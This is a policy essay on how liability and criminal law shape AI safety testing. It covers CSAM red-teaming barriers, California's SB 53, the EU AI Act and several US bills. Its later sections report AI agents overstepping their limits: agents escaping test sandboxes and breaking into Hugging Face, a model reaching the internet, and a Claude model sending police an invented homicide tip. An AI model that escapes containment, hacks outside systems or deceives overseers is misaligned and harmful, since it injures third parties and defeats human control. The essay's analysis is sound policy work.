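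OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death and said that GPT-4o went through thorough mental health testing before its release. That may be a good defence, but a company can't tell a jury that its tests were thorough and then withhold them as privileged. The other side would then get to examine what the testers asked, what they found and what they didn't have time to do.

Despite the Meta case, a developer also takes a legal risk if it doesn't test. A developer with no records can't show that it looked for a danger, and after a serious injury it will have to explain why it has none. Records are most damaging when they show that a company found a danger and did nothing.

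### Whether ignorance is a defence

The *Winters* complaint alleges that the defendants "knew, or should have known" of the risk, a standard phrase in negligence claims. "Should have known" means that a company usually can't avoid liability by saying it never looked for the risk. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Under the Hand formula, the developer in the worked example is also negligent if it skips the test, because testing and fixing costs 3 and prevents expected harm of 10.

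Ignorance is even less of a defense under strict liability. A claimant who alleges a defective design doesn't have to prove what the company knew, although a court must first accept that a chatbot is a product. When the claim is about a missing warning, California courts consider whether the best scientific knowledge available at the time would have revealed the risk.

Ignorance protects a company more where the law requires actual knowledge, as it does for punitive damages and most hacking offences. Even then, wilful blindness can count as knowledge. An executive who cancels a test because he is fairly sure what it will find, and says so in an email, has probably made the company's legal position worse.

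Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance* (1997), an article about toxic products, argues that a manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, because claimants need proof and neither they nor government programmes are likely to do the research. Voluntary research may reveal a long-term risk and give claimants the evidence they lacked. Wagner adds that courts don't reliably grant immunity even to a manufacturer whose testing was exemplary.

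This argument is weaker for a public chatbot than for a chemical. It can take decades to establish that a substance causes cancer, but an expert witness can hold thousands of conversations with a chatbot in a week. The injured user also often has a full transcript. Regulators can run tests too, as New Mexico's investigators did with fake accounts.

It still applies to models that outsiders can't reach. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a claimant's expert who wants to test the version that Lines used will need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order. The same is true of models with reduced safeguards that a developer runs only internally. If one of those causes harm, the developer may be the only party that could have discovered the danger, and the claimant will struggle to prove what a test would have found.

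Courts could respond by making it easier to prove a claim against a company that failed to test. In the worked example, testing would become worthwhile if the chance of successful proof rose from 15% to anything above 30%. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, moves in this direction. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence once a claimant has shown a plausible case. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. The directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, judged by the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a company can't use its own ignorance as a defence.

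## Tests that would produce illegal material

The obvious way to test whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is to prompt it to do so. In the United States, a tester who does this may commit a serious federal crime, even if she deletes the images immediately and the developer promptly fixes the model. The developer's permission doesn't protect her because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a company's safe harbor can't prevent a prosecution.

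### United States law on generated images

Federal law bans producing, distributing, receiving and possessing "child pornography", the statute's term for CSAM. The definition covers photographs of real abuse, images altered so that an identifiable child appears in a sexual scene, and computer-generated images that look just like photographs of a real child. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code separately bans obscene images of children, including drawings, whether or not the children exist.

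The First Amendment limits these bans. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on child pornography made without real children. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that section 1466A avoids this problem by covering only obscene material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford University policy fellow who wrote the main legal analysis of the subject, concludes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not, for example, faked pornographic images of real teenage girls.

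A tester can't safely rely on the legal protection for images that aren't obscene and don't show a real child, because she doesn't know what the model will draw. If its training data included photographs of abuse, it might reproduce a real victim's face. Whether an image of an invented child is obscene depends partly on community standards, which a jury would apply long after the test.

In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin let prosecutors pursue a man accused of using the image model Stable Diffusion to produce obscene images of fictional minors. But the judge dismissed a possession charge because the Supreme Court has long protected the private possession of obscene material at home. Prosecutors appealed. Even if the dismissal stands, it would do little to help a company that keeps test results on its servers.

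Good motives are not a defence if the tester knows what she is producing. Producing an image that violates section 1466A carries five to 20 years in prison, compared with a normal maximum of one year for a first basic offence under the CFAA. A narrow defence exists for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them. It suits an employee who finds an image by accident, but a useful test might need hundreds of prompts. Attempts are also crimes, so a prompt could be risky even if the model refuses. A tester who hoped for a refusal could argue that she never intended to produce anything illegal, but few lawyers would advise her to rely on that argument.

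No general research exemption applies to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection non-profit Thorn, reporting hotlines such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) are allowed to hold CSAM but not to test whether a model can generate it. Only law enforcement is allowed to run such tests, and it might lack the budget or technical expertise.

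### What developers test instead

Some developers avoid the subject entirely, according to Kale and colleagues. Others follow *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide from the Tech Coalition that suggests focusing on content and behaviour that teams can test lawfully.

One substitute is a proxy test, which checks for separate abilities that could combine into a harmful one. Thorn suggests that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult can also draw sexual images of children. To test whether models combine concepts like this, Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blonde people and separate pictures of people in glasses. Given enough training data, the models could draw blonde people in glasses, even though the data included no pictures of them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*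 (Creţu et al., 2025) used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. Its models could still draw children in glasses after the researchers had removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data.

These experiments support Thorn's rule as a warning, but the rule reveals little about a developer's safeguards. Almost any general image model that allows adult nudity will fail the proxy test. The developer needs to know whether a determined offender could get past its filters, and experiments with glasses can't show that because developers don't build filters to block glasses.

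Text-only tests carry less legal risk because the federal ban on child pornography covers only visual material, although obscenity law can still apply to writing. A tester can ask a chatbot for advice on grooming a child and see whether it refuses. She can also disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter blocks requests for illegal images. But if a disguised request gets through, she won't know whether the generator would have produced an illegal image, since the disguise might have led it to produce something harmless.

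Developers can also search their training data for abuse images. Hotlines supply hashes, short codes calculated from known abuse images, so a developer can look for matches without viewing the images. Hashes miss any image that nobody has reported, and the classifiers that look for new ones make mistakes. Kale and colleagues say nobody knows whether removing even 99.9% of the CSAM from a dataset would stop a model from learning to generate it. Clean data also doesn't stop offenders from retraining a downloadable model on abuse images.

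### Pfefferkorn's case for a federal exemption

Pfefferkorn and her colleagues interviewed 52 people, including platform staff, police officers and victims, for a 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM. They found that legal risk is hindering red-teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary, *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. However, they could not secure interviews with the outside firms that companies hire for red-teaming, as Pfefferkorn (2025) notes in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

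David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said that Thorn would do more of this research itself if it knew which parts were legally risky (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but it did not explain how.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor. The alternatives she discusses are weaker:

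- The Justice Department could publish a letter like its 2022 policy on security research, with the same weakness that it could later withdraw it.
- A president could issue an executive order, which the next president could revoke.
- Companies could make private agreements with the department, but this would not work for large numbers of testers.

States can't solve the problem either. Arkansas law, for example, has an exception for adversarial testing, but that exception doesn't bind federal prosecutors.

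Offenders might pose as safety researchers to exploit an exemption, so Pfefferkorn would protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. She has also met resistance from people in Washington who think making red-teaming safer would help big technology companies that deserve punishment.

In early 2026 she wrote about the subject again in the *New York Times*, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of children. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing. She urged Congress to hold immediate hearings, according to a summary by Newser.

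Grok is a poor example of the problem. Users got sexualised images of real people by making simple public requests, and xAI could have found this by testing with photographs of consenting adults. An exemption would matter more to a developer whose safeguards mostly work and who needs to find the prompts that get past them.

### Britain's authorised testers

Under British law, someone charged with possessing an indecent image of a child can argue that they had a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), an English court accepted that genuine research could qualify, but allowed courts to be sceptical of such claims. The defence does not apply to *making* an image, which is what a tester does when a model generates one in response to her prompt. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they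 tested whether models could generate such images.

On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and charities to test whether AI systems can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). One such charity is the Internet Watch Foundation, Britain's reporting hotline, where reports of AI-generated CSAM had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. An earlier version of the bill allowed tests only of systems for generating child abuse images. The minister's letter to the opposition (Hanson, 2025, in *Crime and Policing Bill*) extended the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

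Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a defence for people it has authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or to investigate whether someone built it for that purpose. The Act does not restrict authorisation to particular kinds of organisation, so a university could qualify. The government can attach conditions, make breaking them a crime punishable with a fine, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister, Lord Hanson, presented oversight and mandatory safeguards as part of the plan.

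Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover. For England and Wales, they include:

- making, distributing or possessing indecent images of children;
- possessing written guidance on sexually abusing children;
- possessing extreme pornography;
- creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent;
- possessing, adapting or supplying an AI model optimised to produce CSAM.

The ban on optimised models is new and carries up to five years in prison, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Without a defence, a researcher could commit the offence by obtaining one of these models to study it, even if she never prompted it.

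The list does not include offences under the Computer Misuse Act. An authorised charity could test a model it had downloaded, but would still need the developer's permission to break into non-public parts of a hosted service.

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but the defence depends on regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. By early December there was no sign that the government had made any. Until it makes them, an AI company that generates these images in a test has no more protection than it had before the Act.

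The Act also doesn't require anyone to test. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

### Bills in Congress and the position in Europe

The United States has no federal equivalent. In July 2026 Kale and colleagues were still asking policymakers to let vetted institutions run secure tests, and Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption since.

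Several bills deal with related problems. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect approved companies that store CSAM for the police, but not companies that test models. It passed the Senate in May 2026 and was being held at the desk in the House, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training data* reports on a bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim about CSAM in training data. The *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate on 21 July, would stop federal agencies from using certain models.

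The Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), introduced in June, would make chatbot providers assess risks to children before release and every year afterwards. It would also forbid them from knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that depicts CSAM. A duty to assess risks does not permit a provider to generate illegal images, so a company could have to assess the risk that its chatbot will produce CSAM without directly testing whether it does.

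The European Union has no clear equivalent of the British scheme either. A 2011 directive requires member states to criminalise CSAM, including realistic images of children who don't exist, but prosecutions and many defences depend on national law. German law, for example, exempts possession that serves only to fulfil official or professional duties. A company's safety staff could try to rely on this exemption, but it is far from certain that a court would accept an employer's instructions as enough. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold, 2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can face legal risk just for making a generative model available. A European developer may therefore risk prosecution over CSAM its users generate, without clear permission to test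 whether its model can produce such material.

### The comparison with nuclear secrets

Nuclear weapons knowledge raises a similar problem, and developers have found a partial way around it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret in the United States from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without access to government files. A developer that asks its model for a weapon design may get an answer it can't lawfully share. It also can't easily check whether the answer is right, because the government scientists who know aren't allowed to tell it.

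Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, test its Claude models. The agency can compare the models' answers with classified information and tell the company what to guard against without revealing the secrets. In 2025 the two announced a filter they had developed together to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear topics.

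A similar arrangement for CSAM would need a public body with permission to generate the images and enough engineers to test models repeatedly. American hotlines don't have that permission, and police forces may not have enough engineers. Developers also need less outside expertise than they do for weapons testing. They need a weapons scientist to check a bomb design, but their own staff can usually recognise an abuse image, so they mainly lack permission.

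### Whether authorised testing is worth the risk

The most basic objection is that successful tests create new abuse images. A tester can limit the number by stopping once she has shown that a method works. Software can check and delete the images so that people rarely see them, although somebody must occasionally look at them to check the software's accuracy. Kale and colleagues note that exposure to CSAM can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder.

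American law would have to change before testers could delete test images promptly. Online providers must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC, and since 2024 they have had to preserve the material they report for a year. Test images could also add to the already large number of reports. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the National Association of Attorneys General, puts NCMEC's reports linked to generative AI at about 4,700 in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025. Kale and colleagues give a higher figure of more than 440,000 for the first half of 2025 alone. An exemption should therefore let testers keep a separate, secure log instead of reporting every image.

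A test can harm real children even if nobody outside it sees the results, because the model may reproduce a victim's likeness. Testers can reduce this risk by never using a real child's name or photograph. An invented face is a reasonable substitute in tests of whether a product will sexualise an uploaded picture. These precautions do not help if the model has memorised images of actual victims, so tests of models known to have been trained on CSAM need a stronger justification.

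Data security may be a bigger problem than the images themselves. Offenders could reuse the prompts that worked, even after the testers deleted every image. Testers would therefore have to keep the prompts on isolated machines and share them only with people who can fix the model.

These risks justify requiring testers to get permission in advance, which would be excessive for most AI testing. If anyone could claim afterwards that they had been doing research, people caught with CSAM would claim it too, and courts would have to decide who was telling the truth. But Pfefferkorn's proposal to protect only a company's employees and contractors would let developers choose who examines them.

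The British approach is better on this point because the government, rather than the developer, chooses the testers. It could authorise the Internet Watch Foundation to examine downloadable models whose makers would never invite it. An individual academic would probably struggle to pay the fees and meet the security conditions, but she could work through an authorised institution. An American version could reasonably start from the SAFE KIDS Act's definition of a "qualified researcher". It covers people from universities, non-profits and independent research bodies, and others with relevant expertise, if they can convince the Federal Trade Commission that their work serves the public interest.

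## AI laws and bills that reward, require or punish testing

Britain's scheme for testing image generators permits tests without requiring them. Most recent AI laws instead require the largest developers to look for dangers, but contain little about accidents during testing. Several bills in Congress would add liability for such accidents, and others would let the government stop a model based on its test results.

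### California's duty to publish and report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue who train such models.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what they do when a model crosses a danger threshold, and how they use outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades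 control. Before releasing a new model, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and then checks their claims.

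SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Breaking a promise about testing could already help a claimant in a negligence suit, and it is now also a violation in itself. This gives developers another reason to promise less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the non-profit Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines. There is no evidence that SB 53 caused this, and competition between the companies is at least as likely a reason.

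### Why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to KQED, the break-in at Hugging Face did not count as one because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The agents injured nobody, and there is no sign that they caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

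Three of the four kinds of incident in the statute require harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. Only this fourth kind has an exclusion for evaluations, and it applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

That wording makes the exclusion narrower than KQED suggests. KQED describes an April test in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from its closed environment and send a message. It did so, and also found a way onto the wider internet. Anthropic designed the test to elicit an escape, so the exclusion would probably cover most of what happened. OpenAI designed its hacking test to make agents attack test software, not OpenAI's own network. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not reporting,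 but California could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover the agents' takeover of the service that supplied their software packages. California would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just exploiting a flaw nobody had noticed, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

California doesn't appear to have changed the definition since. In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things the state needed to secure.

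Tests have continued to cause trouble that nobody had to report under SB 53. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then warned AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026), but Congress has not made this a legal duty.

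### Testing duties in New York and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. A developer will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

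The version legislators first passed also counted some events that did no harm, such as a critical failure of technical controls, if they showed an increased risk of serious harm. An escape from a sandbox might well have qualified. The amended Act largely follows California's definition, so a developer probably wouldn't have to report a similar escape in New York either.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to red-team them, which the Act calls adversarial testing. This category normally starts at 10^25 training operations. Developers must document the tests and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

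The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption does little to reduce a developer's duty to test, because the developer must still assess a model's risks before selling it in Europe. It matters more for accidents, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape by an unreleased model may therefore fall outside the Act altogether, even if the model attacks a real company. The July break-in is harder to classify because, according to KQED, it involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

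A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way for developers to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days. This description fits a break-in by an AI agent much better than California's definition does, although a developer could still argue that the exemption for unreleased models takes precedence.

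The code also has unusually detailed rules on outside evaluators. Before release, a signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has looked for evaluators and found none. After release, the signatory must give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

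These terms are much better for a tester than the confidentiality agreements in the American bounty programmes, which have no stated end date. But the company selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. A student who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account gets no protection unless she applies and the company accepts her. The promise is part of a code that regulators supervise, so an evaluator who suffered retaliation would probably have to complain to the AI Office rather than sue.

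### Defences for companies that find their own violations

When a law requires a company to test its AI system, the results can become evidence against the company. Texas and Colorado tried to offset this by giving companies a defence if their own red-teaming uncovered a violation.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, protects a defendant that discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and he must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. He can't seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, so tests before release carry little risk under this Act. The defence remains in place, and the legislature won't meet in regular session again until January 2027.

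The defence offers limited protection because most of the Act's bans on private companies depend on intent. For example, it is illegal to develop a system with the intention of encouraging people to harm themselves. If a red team found that a system did this unintentionally, the company would probably not have broken the Act. A company that intended the behaviour would have little need for a red team to discover it. The defence also applies only to claims under the Act. If a chatbot's user sued over an injury, the company could not use the defence, and the user's lawyers could still demand the test report.

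Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a more useful defence. The Act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a company could easily break it without meaning to. A company had a defence if it found the violation through red-teaming, corrected it and followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk. But the state postponed the Act and, in May 2026, before it came into force, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law appears to drop both the duty of care and the red-teaming defence.

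### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Neither state's defence would have helped OpenAI with an agent that attacked a stranger. The main federal bill on that problem is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced on 1 October 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) mentions only plans to introduce it. Congress has not enacted it.

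The bill would amend the CFAA to deal separately with operators, who run agents, and developers, who make them. The fullest summary is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

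The standard for developers is much lower than the one for operators. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and federal law seldom criminalizes ordinary negligence, although the Clean Water Act does so for some pollution. Murphy says executives could go to prison. But accounts of the bill differ on the standard for developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), published just before the announcement, describes Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness would require proof that somebody at the company knew of the risk and took it anyway.

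The summary by 葉 mentions no exemption for internal tests. The sponsors probably did not want one, since Hawley raised the break-in at Hugging Face, among other incidents, at the hearing the day before. A developer that runs its own agent in its own sandbox would probably count as both operator and developer. It could not deny knowing that the agent could hack, because the test is meant to measure how well the agent hacks. The case would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

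A good sandbox ought to count as a reasonable safeguard, but Stanciuc describes the bill as requiring reasonable limits on models' hacking skills. If the final text referred only to the model, a developer that switched off refusals for a test would have removed the required safeguard, however well it had isolated the machines. Congress could avoid this by stating that containment counts as a safeguard.

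### One hacking test under the old law and the new

Suppose a large Californian developer is planning a month of hacking tests on an unreleased model with reduced refusals. It needs nobody's approval to run them. The table compares its position under current law and under the bill, assuming the developer standard stays at "should have known" and victims could use the CFAA's existing right to sue.

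| | Current law | With the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Follow the company's published framework | The same, and maintain reasonable safeguards against hacking |
| An agent escapes but injures nobody | Probably no duty to report in California; an uncertain one in the EU | No known change |
| Federal prosecution | Prosecutors must prove that someone intended the access | Prosecutors could rely on poor safeguards and what the developer should have known |
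| Suit by the hacked company | Negligence, which often excludes purely financial loss | Also the CFAA, which covers the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in |
| Contracted evaluator that runs the sandbox | Negligence | Also criminal and civil liability as an operator, if it knew of the danger |

This could change the developer's decision. In the earlier negligence example, a $200,000 layer of isolation cut the chance of a harmful escape from 2% to 0.5%, and victims could recover only $2 million of an average $20 million loss. Suppose the bill raised the recoverable amount to $15 million, because the CFAA covers the victim's response costs and some lost revenue.

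Expected cost under current law:

- without the layer: 0.02 × $2 million = $40,000
- with the layer: $200,000

Expected cost under the bill:

- without the layer: 0.02 × $15 million = $300,000
- with the layer: $200,000

The developer skips the layer today but buys it under the bill. The bill has this effect only if it makes more than $10 million of the harm recoverable, because 2% of $10 million is $200,000. An increase in liability that stayed below that threshold would make escapes more expensive for the developer without preventing any.

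If courts wrongly blamed the careful developer for 30% of the escapes that still happened, it would face another $22,500 in expected damages (0.005 × 0.3 × $15 million). The developer would still buy the layer and run the test. But the same expected damages would take almost all the profit of a contracted evaluator that expected to earn $25,000, even before legal fees. The evaluator's director would not accept a small chance of prison for a fee of that size.

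What a developer actually knew would also matter less under the bill than it does under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law quoted by Johnson, argues that after a second or third incident a company can no longer say it didn't know its agents could hack. That argument is weak under the present CFAA, which requires intent, but would be strong under the bill. Developers would also have little reason to avoid learning what their models can do, since a court could judge them by what they should have known.

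### Product liability and a duty of care

In September 2025, Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced another liability bill, the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue when one harmed them (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Hawley compares this to suing the maker of a defective toy car.

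The AI LEAD Act would help a chatbot's users more than people harmed during a test, because product law generally covers things a company supplies to others, and a model that never leaves the developer's machines is not yet for sale. The Act would affect testing mainly through its standard of care. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), from the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes a provision that would make developers liable for harm caused by a "failure to exercise reasonable care". As under negligence law today, a developer's test records could help or hurt its case, depending on whether it had fixed the problems it found. Reason argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy.

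Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, a developer could be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. To avoid discouraging tests, the proposal would need to cover harm from released models as well as harm from testing.

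In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published the text by mid-September. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps.

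This would give developers a reason to test even if nobody had been hurt, because a company without test results would have little to show the secretary. The government would then have those results, which usually ends any privilege over them. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove the reporting duties in California and New York.

### Powers to stop a model

Some bills would make a test result grounds for shutting a model down. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would apply to companies with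 at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. The companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to suspend their models.

Events that could trigger an order include conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, a loss of control, and attempts by a model to hide its abilities or evade shutdown. Often only the developer's own tests would reveal that a model was hiding its abilities, so a developer that looked hard for this behaviour would be more likely to lose the use of its model than one that didn't look. Heavy penalties for concealment could counteract this, but they wouldn't apply to a company that never ran the test. The bill's fines for failing to report run up to $20 million a day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

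Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). By early December, there was no sign that Congress had done so.

Anthropic has proposed a narrower power in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's report. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each large developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to tell the department if they found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

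The draft would partly solve the problem with the Kill Switch Act, because a developer could not avoid an examination by choosing not to test. Its legal duty to report would also presumably override a confidentiality agreement, so evaluators could warn the government without fear of a contract claim. But the developer could still pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. TechCrunch questioned how the system would stop payments from influencing evaluations. An evaluator that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to please the developer, even if this year's fee is fixed.

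Anthropic also has an interest in limiting the government's power, since export controls had shut down two of its most advanced models that summer. The threshold is high enough that none of the incidents reported by October appears to have met it. The draft separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its wording is similar to California's. Unless Congress widened the definition, the draft could extend the gap in SB 53 to the whole country while overriding some state reporting laws.

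Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, asked Congress at the Senate hearing on 30 September to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers have the same access as employees throughout development, according to LaCasse. These researchers would be better placed than periodic testers to notice a series of warnings like those at OpenAI in May and June. They would also see far more confidential material, so it would be more important to settle in advance what they may disclose and who pays if their own test goes wrong.

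### Deterrence, silence and the next Congress

Supporters of new liability think it will make developers more careful. Senators at the September hearing argued that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that existing liability works better than new rules. The case for new liability is strongest where current law leaves a gap, because a threat to sue has little effect if no existing claim fits. Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg, in comments that Stanciuc relays, that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable under current law.

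Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that reports on the break-in would read like a criminal indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The comparison is a good argument for compensating the victims but a weaker one for punishing the company's staff, because an employee who breaks into a server has a guilty mind of their own. Ohm proposed strict liability only for serious physical injuries and deaths, according to LaCasse. Johnson reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, doubts that amending the CFAA would necessarily help, partly because such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology.

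Republican critics at the hearing worried mostly about China. Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must keep developing its capabilities and not fall behind, according to Roll Call. Liability for badly contained tests would slow development somewhat, but developers also lose time when they have to rebuild their systems after a break-in.

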